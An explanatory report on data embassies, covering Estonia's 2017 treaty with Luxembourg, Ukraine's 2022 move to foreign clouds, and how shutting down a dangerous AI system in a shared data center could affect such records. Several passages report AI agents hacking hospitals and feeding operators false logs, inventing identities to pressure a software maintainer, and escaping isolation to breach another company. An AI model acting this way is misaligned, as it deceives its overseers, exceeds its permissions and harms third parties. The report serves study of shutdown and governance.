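# Protection of foreign governments' data held in data centers abroad, and what it means for shutting down a dangerous AI system

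## Why governments keep records abroad and what a shutdown would hit

Some governments keep essential records, such as population, land and tax registers, on servers in other countries. They do this so that a war, cyberattack or flood at home does not destroy the proof of who is a citizen and who owns which land. Estonia keeps copies of its registers in Luxembourg under a 2017 treaty, and Ukraine moved registers to foreign commercial clouds within a few weeks in 2022.

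Commercial data centers also run AI systems. If one of these systems is doing serious damage and the firm running it cannot or will not stop it, the obvious remedy is to switch off the machines. This may also take down a foreign state's registers if they are in the same building and share the same power supply and cables.

The guest state is the state whose data is held abroad, and the host state is the country where the data center stands. The acting state is another country that wants the AI system disabled. A cloud company is a firm, such as Amazon Web Services or Microsoft, that owns servers and rents them to many customers. A shared site is a data center whose customers include both a guest state and the operator of an AI system.

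Lawyers who write about state data abroad and researchers who write about AI shutdown have mostly worked separately, so the law on a shutdown that affects such data has to be inferred from treaties, court cases and articles on other subjects. It is also unclear whether the data with the strongest legal protection is the data most at risk. Estonia's treaty with Luxembourg covers a dedicated space that the Luxembourg state provides. Government registers in a commercial cloud are more likely to be housed near an AI system, and they seem to have much weaker protection.

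### Why states send records abroad

In 2007 a series of cyberattacks shut down government and private websites in Estonia. Estonia blamed Russia, and the Kremlin denied involvement. Estonia had a lot to lose, because its 1.3 million people can pay taxes, vote and look up health records with a national ID card (Talmazan, *Why this tiny Baltic nation is building a digital embassy*). Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 raised another worry, that a state might lose the territory its servers stand on. Monaco's reason for keeping records abroad is its size. It covers about three-quarters of a square mile, so whatever destroyed its main servers would probably also reach a backup on its own territory.

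Governments keep records abroad to protect them from accidents as much as from enemies. The Tony Blair Institute's *Digital Embassies and AI Sovereignty* (2026) cites a fire at a South Korean government data center that interrupted digital services and caused significant data loss.

A data embassy is a set of servers abroad that hold a state's data under a treaty or law, with protections modelled on those of an embassy. The institute uses "digital embassy" for a wider arrangement that may also run live government services, or AI workloads, from abroad. It divides the possible uses into four tiers. The first and lowest is plain backup. The second is the ability to restart state systems from abroad, and the third is the ability to keep delivering public services when the administration at home no longer works normally. The fourth is access to computing power or AI that a state could not build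 for itself.

That top tier directly affects the shutdown problem. Most countries cannot pay for all the AI infrastructure they will want, and the institute suggests that they pool their demand in trusted host countries. If they do, government registers will more often be deliberately housed near large AI systems. The institute is recommending this model as well as describing it, so we don't yet know how many states will adopt it.

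### Halls, clouds and copies

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines a data center as a large collection of networked, high-power servers for remote computation. The servers stand in racks, which are metal cabinets roughly as tall as a person. A large site has several halls filled with rows of racks. Each hall may have its own electrical switchgear and cooling, but the halls often share a grid connection, backup generators and the fiber cables that leave the building.

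How easy it is to separate two customers' systems depends on what they rent. In a colocation site the operator rents out space, power and cooling, and customers bring their own servers, so a guest state's machines stand in a known cage or hall. In a public cloud the company owns the servers and rents out parts of them. Software divides one physical server into several "virtual machines" that behave like separate computers, so unrelated customers may share the same hardware. Storage is shared in a similar way, with one database spread across many disks. There may be no single machine that a technician could leave switched on to be sure of keeping the land register running. Large AI systems are usually easier to find inside a building, because they need racks of specialised chips with heavy power and cooling, and companies tend to put those racks together.

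The way cloud companies spread out their data centers also affects what a shutdown can reach. Amazon Web Services (AWS) divides its network into separate geographic regions, and each region into availability zones. According to AWS's *Availability Zones*, a zone is one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. Zones in one region are up to about 100 kilometres apart. A single fire or flood should not hit two of them, but a system can write data to both at once with a delay of a few milliseconds.

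AWS is guarding against natural disasters and failures of power, water or fiber. A government order is different because a region normally lies within one country, so the host state's order can cover all its zones. Copies in another region would be outside that order, but AWS does not make them automatically; the customer has to arrange them. A guest state that has not done so may have several copies, all under the same host state's jurisdiction.

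What a shutdown costs the guest state depends on what the data abroad is for:

- A *backup copy* is there for later recovery, while the original runs at home. Estonia's first registers in Luxembourg were of this kind: copies of the main servers, which Estonia updated at intervals that differed from case to case. If the site goes dark for a day, hardly anyone notices, though the guest state has lost its insurance for that day and the copy falls behind.
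- A *live service* is a system that citizens and officials are using now, for instance when a border guard checks a passport or a notary records the sale of a house. Cutting it off stops that work at once, even if no data disappears.
- An *only surviving copy* is what remains when the originals are gone. A short outage may do it little harm, but destruction is permanent.

A register can move from one of these categories to another without any change to the servers abroad. For example, if a missile destroys the ministry's data center at home, the backup abroad becomes the only copy.

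### What counts as a dangerous AI system

Researchers use "loss of control" for the extreme case. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) uses the definition from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, in which nobody controls the AI systems any longer and people could regain control only at enormous cost, if at all. This definition is too narrow for the problem of shared sites, because shutting down any one building would do little against a system that has already copied itself to thousands of machines.

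A more modest scenario raises harder legal questions. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself. A mid-sized firm has adapted it for commercial cyber operations and runs it on rented capacity in a colocation data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including utilities and hospitals, and begins to extract payments. It feeds the firm false logs, so the firm's monitoring shows nothing wrong. The company that developed the underlying model has no control over the agent or the hardware.

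A dangerous AI system is one that is doing serious harm or is about to, that its operator cannot or will not stop, and that runs on hardware somebody has located. The last condition can be hard to meet. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists finding the physical hardware first among its measures for an emergency shutdown. Colgan and colleagues point out that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the possible sites are more numerous, smaller and less visible.

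No public incident yet fits the whole definition, but two from July 2026 come close to parts of it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. It gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the agents took 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs, and a single model, Anthropic's Mythos 5, took 17 of them. In the worst sequence, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented online identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no resulting harm.

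AISI ended the runs and isolated the machines within an hour of the first alert, which it could do because the machines were its own. But the behaviour had begun three days before the alert, and AISI needed help from GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left there.

The other case began inside OpenAI. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) describes an internal test in which some 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart found a way to communicate and reached the open internet. About 700 of them then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. A victim that does not know the source of an attack can defend its own network, but it cannot tell any government which data center to shut down.

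RAND, an American research organisation, came close to testing whether a government would know what to do with the address if it had one, in four role-playing exercises that began in spring 2025. Participants played the senior officials who advise the US president on national security (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). They first faced a cyberattack of unknown origin on vehicles, drones, water and power systems, with 26 people dead in Los Angeles. A week later in game time, they learned that uncontrolled AI agents had caused it and were spreading worldwide.

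Participants in the two-hour games wanted a plan for identifying, tracking and shutting down compromised systems, and indicated that the United States had neither thought one through nor built the capabilities for it. Isolating data centers that might be compromised was among the few measures they favoured regardless of who the attacker was. When they asked which infrastructure to disconnect, they relied on the Department of Homeland Security's list of critical sectors, where a foreign government's land register does not obviously belong. Because the games were short and 33 of the 50 participants were analysts rather than current or former officials, they are weak evidence about what secret plans exist. They are better evidence about which measures these participants consider first.

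### From one account to the whole building

A shutdown plan also has to cover what must keep running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity* (2026) lists this among the things to settle beforehand, along with who may authorise the stop. The law provides little guidance so far. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam and found binding requirements on stopping in only seven. None of the forty fully explains how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve, or when operation may resume.

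The available steps range roughly from narrow to broad. The effects in the table apply if the guest state's registers and the AI system are in different halls.

| Step | Who can take it | Effect on the registers |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the AI operator's account | Cloud company | None |
| Unplug the AI servers or isolate their hall | Cloud company or site operator | None, if the halls have separate power and network feeds |
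| Cut the site's network | Site operator, telecom carriers | Data stays intact, but nobody can reach or update it |
| Cut the site's power | Site operator; the utility, for the grid connection | Registers go offline; stored data normally survives |
| Remote cyber operation | Host or acting state | Anything from none to deletion, depending on how well the attackers keep to their target |
| Physical strike | Armed forces | Possible permanent loss |

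The narrow steps are plainly better for the guest state, and sometimes they will be enough. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) treats unplugging particular chips or servers, while the rest of the building keeps its power, as a separate option that cameras or inspectors could confirm. It also warns that unplugging a whole data center would harm any important non-AI computing inside, and concludes that operators should avoid housing such computing with AI. A land register is one example of this non-AI computing.

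Narrow steps fail in predictable ways, though. An agent may hold passwords and accounts that no human knows about, or the site operator may refuse to act. A company may also be unable to carry out an order as narrowly as it is written. In June 2026 the US government told Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models. The company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A cloud company that cannot tell which disks hold whose data would face a similar choice.

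The broader steps are not certain to work. Blocking the network requires action by many private firms, and one missed path may be enough for the agent to stay connected. Cutting the grid connection may have no effect for a while, since on-site backup power kept data centers running in two recent events that Colgan and colleagues examined. Their analysis covers American authorities acting at home. A state acting abroad has less power because it cannot give orders to the site operator or the utility.

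This is why the list includes remote operations and strikes, which an acting state could carry out without anyone's cooperation in the host state. A careful cyber operation might still cause less disruption than a power cut. The RAND participants' ideas ranged from isolating one infected data center to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics regardless of who owns them. Commercial data centers have already been physically attacked, in the 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

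### An invented example

The following case is invented. A cloud company owns a data center in host state H. One hall holds the population, land and tax registers of guest state G. In another, a private firm runs an AI system on rented servers. The halls have separate switchgear, but they share the grid connection, the backup generators and the fiber routes out of the building. Acting state A discovers that the AI system is breaking into the computer systems of its hospitals and electricity companies, and traces the activity to this building. The firm does not answer. A asks H to intervene, and H hesitates.

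The case has three variants:

- **Backup.** G's registers run normally at home, the hall in H holds a copy, and there is another copy elsewhere.
- **Live service.** G's officials and citizens use the registers in H every day. A copy exists elsewhere, but G would need several days to bring it into use.
- **Only copy.** G has lost its servers at home, and the data in H is all that remains. G is not running any services from it at the moment.

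How the variants rank in severity depends on the step. If H cuts the building's power for two days, the live service is disrupted most, and the only copy will probably be intact when the power returns. If A destroys the building, G can rebuild the live service from its other copy within days, but it can't recover registers whose only copy was there. A may also not know which variant it faces, since a state at war has good reason to keep the location of its last copy secret.

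## The 2017 agreement between Estonia and Luxembourg

Estonia was sending copies of its registers abroad long before it had a data embassy. For the master's thesis *Estonia's Data Embassy Initiative*, Kolessova (2023) interviewed five people, most of whom had helped build the project. One described how officials used to copy databases onto hard drives and send them to Estonian embassies in diplomatic bags. Officials typically made such backups two to four times a year. The drives, kept in safes, preserved the data but could not run a service such as the land register.

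Estonia considered several improvements. One was to build server rooms inside its embassies, where the law already protected them, but embassy staff were not trained to run servers or fend off cyberattacks, and embassies might not control their own telecommunications. Estonia also tested commercial clouds with Microsoft. Microsoft, which sells such services, reported in *Diplomatic immunity for data* (2017) that running selected government services this way was feasible and largely consistent with Estonian law. Estonian officials still did not want their most sensitive registers in commercial clouds. A former chief information officer of the government told Kolessova that larger countries might use control over the data to manipulate Estonia.

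Estonia looked for a friendly state that would rent it a closed-off room in a proper data center. Britain was the first choice, but technical and bureaucratic complications slowed the project and it was never completed. Luxembourg agreed to provide the room. A rented server room does not automatically have legal protection as an embassy does, so the two governments had to write protections for it.

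### Why the Vienna Convention was not enough

The Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations (1961), the treaty that protects embassies, bars the host state's officials from entering the premises of a diplomatic mission, meaning the buildings it uses for its work. Estonia's server room would have no ambassador and would do no diplomatic work, so Estonia could not have been confident that the Convention would prevent a Luxembourg court from seizing the servers at a creditor's request. The Convention also protects a mission's archives wherever they are, but it is doubtful whether a country's entire population register counts as part of those archives.

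The two prime ministers signed the agreement on 20 June 2017. The Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi* (2017), the bill that asked Luxembourg's parliament to approve the agreement, includes its text and an explanatory memorandum from Luxembourg's foreign ministry. In the preamble, the parties place the agreement "in the spirit of" the Convention but add, without giving reasons, that the Convention is "not sufficient to set a legal framework" for hosting data. All five of Kolessova's interviewees named the legal groundwork as a challenge, and two recalled that it had been unclear whether the Convention would apply at all. In a motion he tabled on the day of the vote, the Luxembourg deputy Fernand Kartheiser offered the explanation that the drafters of 1961 could not have anticipated digital technology. He wanted the government to work for an update of the conventions themselves.

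The memorandum describes the protections as largely inspired by the Convention, but states that the Convention does not apply and that the site is not an embassy, legally or diplomatically. The agreement gives people no privileges, so an Estonian technician who comes to replace a disk has no diplomatic immunity under it.

This contradicts a common description of the data embassy as Estonian soil. New Eastern Europe (2017) called it "a piece of foreign territory within another country's borders". Even the Luxembourg government's *E-embassies in Luxembourg*, a page for the general public, describes such data centers as "sovereign territory of the country that owns the data". A real embassy is part of the host state's territory, though the Convention restricts what the host's officials may do there. The Estonian room is likewise part of Luxembourg's territory, and Estonia pays rent for it. Luxembourg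 law applies inside except where the treaty displaces it, and the parliamentary committee that examined the bill gave tax rules as an example. Estonia has the protections listed in the treaty's articles and has to argue for any others from general international law.

Legal scholars are still working out what kind of arrangement this is. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Rachovitsa on the Data Embassy Model* (2026), Mando Rachovitsa of the University of Nottingham calls it a *sui generis* (one of a kind) treaty regime and writes that the treaty gives the data center diplomatic status. That seems to go further than the memorandum, though the two are compatible if "diplomatic status" means diplomatic-type protections that come from this treaty alone. Jovan Kurbalija considers "embassy" a misnomer for a protected data vault, according to the summary of his argument in Digital Watch's *Rethinking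 the digital embassy concept*.

Whether the data center counts as an embassy matters when the agreement's text is unclear, because courts and foreign ministries have decades of practice on what embassy protection includes. If the protection comes only from the agreement, an arbitrator need not follow that practice, although the reference to the "spirit" of the Convention gives Estonia a good argument that the arbitrator should.

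### What the treaty makes inviolable

Article 1 defines "the premises" as a dedicated data center space that Luxembourg provides for Estonian systems. It defines "the data centre" more broadly, as the facility and its associated components, such as telecommunications. Most of the protective clauses refer to "the premises", so they cover a room or hall and its contents. Under this wording, the building's generators, its switchgear and the fiber outside the room are not themselves inviolable.

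Inviolability normally means that the authorities may not enter, search, seize or interfere with something, and must protect it from others who try to. Article 3(1) makes the premises inviolable "and thus exempt from search, requisition, attachment or execution". Requisition means taking property for public use, attachment means freezing it by court order to secure a claim, and execution means seizing it to enforce a judgment.

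None of these four describes cutting off the electricity from outside the room. Whether a power cut would breach Article 3 depends on whether the list is a full definition of "inviolable" or only a set of examples. The wider reading, that these are examples, seems better to me because the treaty is modelled on diplomatic law, but the word "thus" gives Luxembourg an argument for the narrow one. Estonia has a simpler argument under Article 2, which obliges Luxembourg to provide the premises "in full working condition", since a server room without power is hardly in that condition.

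Under Article 5, the servers and licences that Estonia installs are immune from every form of legal process. A company that wins a lawsuit against Estonia therefore can't have the servers seized to pay the debt.

Under Article 4, Luxembourg must take all appropriate measures to protect the premises from intrusion or damage. Measures count as appropriate if they match the protection Luxembourg gives itself, so Estonia cannot demand better security than Luxembourg's own facilities have. The memorandum guarantees that the building's physical security meets NATO standards, but Article 4 does not.

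The treaty also restricts entry less than the memorandum, under which nobody may enter without Estonia's authorisation. Article 3(2) of the treaty keeps out only officials and others "exercising any public authority" of Luxembourg. A private technician working for the site operator is not obviously covered, unless the government has sent them. To keep the technician out, Estonia would have to rely on Luxembourg's duty to prevent intrusion, or on the lease. The article does not cover officials of other countries either, and the Cyber Law Toolkit's *Diplomatic and consular law* quotes one government's position that agreements of this type bind only their parties.

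Estonia has obligations as well. Article 7 forbids any use of the premises that is incompatible with the treaty's purpose or with other rules of international law. If Estonia used the room to attack someone else's network, it would breach this article. But the treaty has no provision ending the protection in that case, so Luxembourg would still have to think carefully before sending in the police.

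### The exception for emergencies

Luxembourg's officials normally need approval from Estonia's authorised representative before they enter. Article 3(2) lets them assume they have it if there is a fire, or if "other emergencies" call for protective action at once and could put safety at risk.

An ordinary embassy has no such exception, so the data embassy has less protection in this respect. Under the 1961 Convention, firefighters need the head of mission's consent to enter an embassy even when the building is burning. Consulates, which have somewhat weaker protection under a separate 1963 convention, are closer to the Estonian model. The host may assume consent to enter a consulate in a fire or other disaster that calls for prompt protective action, though the agreement's term "emergencies" is arguably wider than "disaster".

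The scope of the exception is unsettled. On a narrow reading, the word "fire" limits the other emergencies to similar physical hazards in or near the room, such as a flood or a gas leak. On a wide reading, any urgent danger qualifies, because the article does not specify whose safety must be at risk or where. A dangerous AI system elsewhere in the building would be a hard case that falls between the two readings.

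The parliamentary record is little help. The Chambre des Députés' *Dossier consolidé Projet de loi 7185* (2023) collects the papers on the bill. The committee's report in it mentions only that there is an exception for emergencies. The minutes record questions about the economic benefits, the state's capacity to host the data and the reasons states store data abroad. Luxembourg's Council of State, which reviews bills, raised no objection to the treaty and asked for a French version of its title. Parliament approved the bill by 58 votes to 2 on 14 November 2017.

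Even on the wide reading, the exception presumes approval only to *enter*. The bans on search and requisition, and the inviolability of the archives, have no emergency exception. A firefighter may go in to put out a fire, but this doesn't entitle an investigator who follows to copy a disk.

It is also unclear what happens if Estonia's representative is reached and refuses entry. A presumption usually gives way when the facts are known, which suggests that an express refusal would keep officials out. But a rule that let one person block the fire brigade would defeat the purpose of the exception. Luxembourg would probably act despite the refusal and argue its case with Estonia afterward.

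### Registers as archives

Article 6 classifies everything Estonia stores in the room as "archives of the Republic of Estonia" and makes those archives inviolable. International law has long protected official archives, so the parties could give servers an existing legal status instead of inventing one.

The archives include "information systems" as well as data, so the software that runs a register is also protected. The treaty therefore gives the same protection to a backup copy, a live service and an only surviving copy, although a shutdown would harm them in very different ways. As with the premises, the article protects the archives against search, requisition, attachment and execution, but there is no separate promise that the data will stay available.

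Luxembourg must treat the data center's official communications like those of a diplomatic mission. Estonia may use encryption and diplomatic couriers, and Article 6(5) prohibits censorship and restrictions "of any kind". Taken literally, this means Luxembourg may not order an operator to cut the network link to the room holding Estonia's servers, even if no official goes near them.

Article 6(6) applies to interruptions caused by *force majeure*, which the treaty defines as unforeseeable events beyond the parties' control and not due to their error or negligence. If a storm brings down the network, the Estonian room gets the same priority for restoration as diplomatic missions. The clause does not create any priority for restoring electricity. A deliberate order from Luxembourg's government would not fit the definition, since the government controls whether to give it.

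### Disputes, notice and a missing government

If negotiation fails, either government can take a dispute to three arbitrators. Each side appoints one within two months, and those two choose a president who is a national of neither country. If the tribunal is still incomplete three months after the request, either side may ask the President of the International Court of Justice to make the appointments. The tribunal's decision is final and binding.

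This procedure is much too slow for an emergency. The treaty provides no way to get an urgent ruling before the tribunal is formed, so arbitrators would most likely decide months later whether Luxembourg had been entitled to act. Their jurisdiction might also be open to challenge, because EU law is part of the law governing the agreement and EU members have promised not to take disputes about the EU treaties to outside tribunals.

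Either party may end the agreement, but only with 24 months' notice, so Luxembourg can't lawfully drop its obligations during a crisis by withdrawing.

Under Article 10(4), Luxembourg may afterwards hand the archives and equipment only to Estonia's authorised representative. If it is impossible to identify one, Luxembourg must protect them as it protects its own archives, and may pass them on only to "a legal representative of the Republic of Estonia".

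The clause seems intended for a case in which Estonia is occupied. The Soviet Union annexed Estonia in 1940, and many Western governments refused to recognise the annexation for the next half-century. If Estonia were occupied again, both the occupier in Tallinn and a government in exile might demand the population register. Luxembourg would have to decide which of them legally represented Estonia, and the treaty contains no test for this.

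The custody rule also applies only after the agreement is terminated. If Estonia's representative disappeared while the agreement was in force, Luxembourg would still have to protect the room, but its officials could enter only in an emergency because nobody could approve an ordinary visit.

### What Estonia stores and how it checks the copies

The room holds ten priority databases, according to Kolessova. They include the population register, the records of identity documents, the land register (who owns a plot), the cadastre (where the plot is) and the business register. The others are the register of taxable persons, the treasury's information system, the pension insurance register, the *State Gazette*, which publishes the country's laws, and e-File, a system for court and other legal proceedings.

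The OECD's *Establishing the first Data Embassy in the world*, which reproduces Estonia's own account of the project from 2017, explains that essential registers such as the land register exist, and count as evidence, only in digital form.

Estonia runs its own systems inside the room. Its Centre of Registers and Information Systems builds and operates the technical side, and its Information System Authority is responsible for security. The treaty names the state's IT centre, the CTIE, on the Luxembourg side. The project was in its final installation phase by the end of 2017, according to the CTIE's *Rapport d’activité 2017*, and was due to start operating in 2018.

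Keeping a distant copy up to date is harder than making it. Suppose the link between Tallinn and Luxembourg fails and both sites go on accepting entries. If one records that a house now belongs to Anna and the other that it belongs to Boris, Estonia will have two conflicting land registers when the link returns. The OECD account describes this as one of the main technical problems. Estonia needed a way to prove a single set of entries in a single order, even when communication was imperfect.

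Some datasets could have a real-time copy and others a periodic backup, according to e-Estonia (2020), a fact sheet from the government's information office. But Luxembourg's parliamentary committee heard that the site would have no connection to the internet. Both can be true if Estonia uses a private line, though neither source describes one.

Estonia uses a system called KSI to check whether anyone has tampered with a copy, according to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*. Such systems rely on a hash function, which turns a file $x$ of any length into a short fingerprint $H(x)$. Changing a single character in the file produces a different fingerprint. Estonia can register $H(x)$ in a ledger that is very hard to alter unnoticed. A technician can later compute the fingerprint $H(y)$ of the copy $y$ in Luxembourg. If $H(y) \neq H(x)$, the copy has changed.

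A match is strong evidence that the copy is intact, but the copy may still be out of date. The check also can't repair files, so if somebody deletes or corrupts them, Estonia needs another good copy.

It is less clear how much the data embassy can do beyond backup. e-Estonia says it can run the most critical services, which would make it a live service in a crisis. Kolessova's interviewees were satisfied with it as a backup and reported frequent tests of the copies. But one said the procedure for collecting and transferring data was not yet ideal, and Estonia's own digital strategy for 2030 describes the site's functionality as limited. Most of the interviewees had worked on the project, so their criticisms are probably more informative than their praise. Estonia had not yet needed the site in a real crisis, which one interviewee considered the only way to measure its effectiveness.

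The basic arrangement has changed little since then. The two countries extended the original five-year contract in early 2023. Estonia announced in 2021 that it planned another data embassy, outside Europe, but by 2023 it had paused the search for a location. In an abstract from November 2026, Rachovitsa still treats Luxembourg as the place where Estonia hosts and runs critical data and services. The company that apparently owns the building has moved into cloud and AI services.

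### Who owns the building

Published accounts differ on where the room is. DW's *World's first 'data embassy'*, written shortly before the signing, and Digital Watch's *Estonia backed-up national data in its data embassy in Luxemburg* both place it in Betzdorf, a municipality in eastern Luxembourg. This is plausible, since the CTIE's *Rapport d’activité 2016* describes the opening of a new high-security data center there.

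According to the Luxembourg government's page on e-embassies, however, an extension of Estonia's government cloud has been in a data center of LuxConnect, a Luxembourg operator, since 2018. Kolessova places it in LuxConnect's building at Bissen, along with the data embassy that Monaco set up in 2021, but the government page mentions Bissen only in connection with Monaco. LuxConnect seems the more likely host, because the government's statement is official and describes a site in operation, whereas DW was describing a plan. The governments may also prefer to keep the address vague.

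The Luxembourg state owns the data center in either case. The CTIE is part of the administration, and the Luxembourg government (2025) describes LuxConnect as a private company that the state owns entirely. Both fit the OECD's description of the data center as government-owned. The treaty requires Luxembourg only to provide a dedicated space, so it could in principle rent that space from a commercial landlord.

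A state-owned data center can have customers other than the state. At Betzdorf the known neighbour is a public body, the European Commission, which moved a data center there from Brussels in 2016. LuxConnect describes itself as a "multi-tenant" operator, meaning that several customers share its sites. Many of its clients were financial institutions, according to Corporate News' *LUXCONNECT's unique multi-tier data centre DC 1.3* (2016). If the Estonian room is in a LuxConnect building, private firms may well be using other halls in the same building.

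Some of those firms could be running AI. LuxConnect owns 60 percent of Clarence, a cloud company whose services include AI applications for public bodies and businesses, as a minister told the Chambre des Députés (2024). The CTIE, Luxembourg's own contact point for the Estonian room, planned to use Clarence to expand the government's cloud and offer AI services. The treaty gives Estonia exclusive use of its room but does not restrict who may rent the neighboring rooms. This weakens the assumption that a dedicated, state-provided space keeps protected data away from commercial AI, although it does not show that a large AI system is in the same building as Estonia's registers.

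LuxConnect's site also has a Tier IV certificate, the highest grade for data centers. The site therefore has duplicate components and power circuits, so a single breakdown does not interrupt the computers. The duplication protects Estonia's registers, but, like backup generators, it would also make an AI system on the same circuits harder to switch off.

A private company with space next to Estonia's would not share its legal protection. The committee's minutes from October 2017 record that private companies cannot have the privilege of "unité", evidently a misprint for "immunité". Luxembourg's authorities could therefore enter the company's hall under ordinary national law, but not the Estonian room next to it. The treaty has no specific rule for generators or cables that serve both.

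## Ukraine's 2022 move to foreign commercial clouds

Estonia opened its server room in Luxembourg the year after the two governments signed a treaty for it. Ukraine began arranging to move its registers abroad on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded. It had no treaty with a host state, and its own law apparently did not yet allow the move.

### A law that kept registers at home

Before the invasion, Ukrainian law required certain government data and some private data to stay on servers in Ukraine, according to Amazon, which has published a detailed account of the migration. Amazon and Mykhailo Fedorov, then minister of digital transformation, both give the usual version of events, in which parliament lifted this rule a week before the war. Fedorov wrote in 2025 that the new law "allowed for the transfer of registries abroad", as quoted in dev.ua's *The government supported a resolution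 on regulating cloud services* (2025).

The text of the law contradicts them. The Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine's *Про хмарні послуги* ("On Cloud Services"), dated 17 February 2022, lets public bodies rent cloud services in general, but Article 11 forbids them to use clouds or data centers abroad for state secrets, restricted official information or the registers that Ukrainian laws establish.

The law took effect on 16 September 2022, months after the war began, according to the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Аналіз регуляторного впливу до проекту постанови Кабінету Міністрів України*, an impact analysis for later cloud rules. Amazon and Fedorov may have confused it with the measures that followed the start of the war in March.

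### From London to Kyiv

On the day of the invasion, Liam Maxwell, who runs AWS's work with governments, had lunch with Ambassador Vadym Prystaiko at the Ukrainian embassy in London. They wrote a list of the data the state most needed to save, including the population register, land and property records, tax payments, bank records, education registers and anti-corruption databases, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Out of a war zone and into the cloud*. Several of these are also among the ten databases Estonia keeps in Luxembourg.

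AWS then sent Snowballs, rugged storage units about the size of a suitcase. A customer copies data onto them on site, and AWS can then load it into its cloud. The Stack reports that three Snowballs went from Dublin to Poland, where Ukrainian officials collected them and took them by land to Kyiv. Amazon says they reached Kraków on Saturday morning and their destinations in Ukraine that night and early on Sunday, less than three days after the lunch.

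Each device holds up to 80 terabytes, according to Nextgov's *Ukraine Tech Chief* (2022). Three full devices would carry 240 terabytes, or about 2 percent of the 10 petabytes that Amazon later reported. The rest must have travelled over networks, on further trips or on other devices. The Los Angeles Times reports that much of the data went over secure connections, while loaded Snowballs went back to Amazon. When The Stack asked Maxwell whether the devices had left Ukraine, he declined to answer for security reasons.

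Nobody has published a list of the countries that now hold the data. The Los Angeles Times says only that the data is distributed around the world. A state that wanted to disable an AI system in a commercial data center therefore could not tell from public records whether the building also held Ukrainian registers.

Most of this story comes from Amazon. Maxwell is the main source for the newspaper reports, and Fedorov praised the company at its own conference in Las Vegas, where he signed a memorandum with Amazon on further cooperation. Ukraine's digital ministry has since confirmed the delivery of the Snowballs within 48 hours, so there is little reason to doubt the main events. Fedorov's statement that AWS "saved the Ukrainian government and economy" deserves more caution, because he was thanking a donor that had spent about $75 million on the effort by late 2022.

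### Permission after the fact

Ukraine's government seems to have first permitted the use of foreign clouds on 12 March 2022. Its Resolution 263 allowed state and local authorities to place their systems in cloud storage outside Ukraine, according to Transparency International Ukraine's *Backup copies of public registers are allowed to be located abroad*.

Three days later Ukraine's parliament passed a broader law, *Про внесення змін до деяких законів України щодо забезпечення функціонування інформаційно-комунікаційних систем*. It lets public bodies move registers and backups to foreign clouds and run the registers from there. They may also store encrypted copies on physical media abroad, including in Ukrainian embassies. These permissions apply during martial law and for six months afterwards. The law excludes Russia, states under Ukrainian sanctions, and members of customs or military unions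 with them.

Parliament's official newspaper did not publish this law until 30 June, and it took effect the next day. No specific rule appears to have authorised moving registers abroad during the first two weeks of the war, though general martial-law powers may have covered it. For the next three and a half months, the permission depended on a government resolution. Since September 2022, the ban in the cloud law and the wartime permission have both been in force. The permission is later and more specific, so it presumably prevails while it lasts.

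The Cabinet of Ministers of Ukraine's *Деякі питання забезпечення функціонування державних інформаційних ресурсів* (2022), known as Resolution 1500, then set detailed rules. A public body that wants to host a register abroad needs the consent of the SBU, Ukraine's security service, which has ten working days to answer. State secrets and restricted official information may not leave the country. The body must encrypt confidential data in its backups, and only the register's owner and administrators may have the keys. It must also give the state's communications security service the data center's address.

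Ukraine's government should know which data centers hold its data, even if others don't. Encryption stops a cloud company or a foreign police force from reading the data, but it doesn't keep the servers running.

These rules all apply to Ukrainian officials. Ukraine's parliament can decide where the country's registers may go, but it can't oblige another country not to interfere with those held there.

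### Why Ukraine used commercial sites

Ukraine had no time for a treaty like Estonia's, which had taken nearly five months to get from signature to a vote in Luxembourg's parliament. In late February 2022, many people feared that Kyiv would fall and that its data would be destroyed. AWS already had data centers, devices it could ship from Dublin, and engineers who could teach Ukrainian officials to use the system. Even the SBU check that Ukraine introduced later could take longer than the devices took to reach Kyiv after the London lunch.

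Commercial clouds were the only way to move dozens of systems at once and have them ready to run in the time Ukraine had. Ukraine could have put encrypted drives in its embassies, as Estonia once did, but these would only have been backups. A friendly government could also lend servers, as Poland did for one register.

Commercial clouds also appealed to Ukraine because a cloud company can spread data over many sites. "You can't take out the cloud with a cruise missile," Maxwell told the Los Angeles Times. Relying on this was reasonable in 2022, when the data centers at risk were in Ukraine, but it looks less safe since the 2026 strikes on Amazon's sites in the Gulf.

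### What the figures count

The published figures are easy to confuse because some count registers and others count customers or stored data. GigaLaw's *Ukrainian Government Officials Start Storing Data Outside Country* contains the earliest official number, from George Dubinskiy, a deputy digital minister. Panfilovych's *Amazon helped Ukraine bring 10 million gigabytes of data from government agencies* contains Amazon's first figures, which the company later updated.

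| Date | Figure | What it counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | About 150 registers | Registers or backups already abroad, plus others still under discussion | GigaLaw |
| 2022 | 27 ministries, 61 migrations | State customers and state projects at AWS only | Panfilovych |
| April 2023 | 42 government authorities, 100 migrations | The same, after further moves | Amazon |
| February 2025 | More than 100 registers and other systems | State systems in the cloud, with no breakdown by country | dev.ua |

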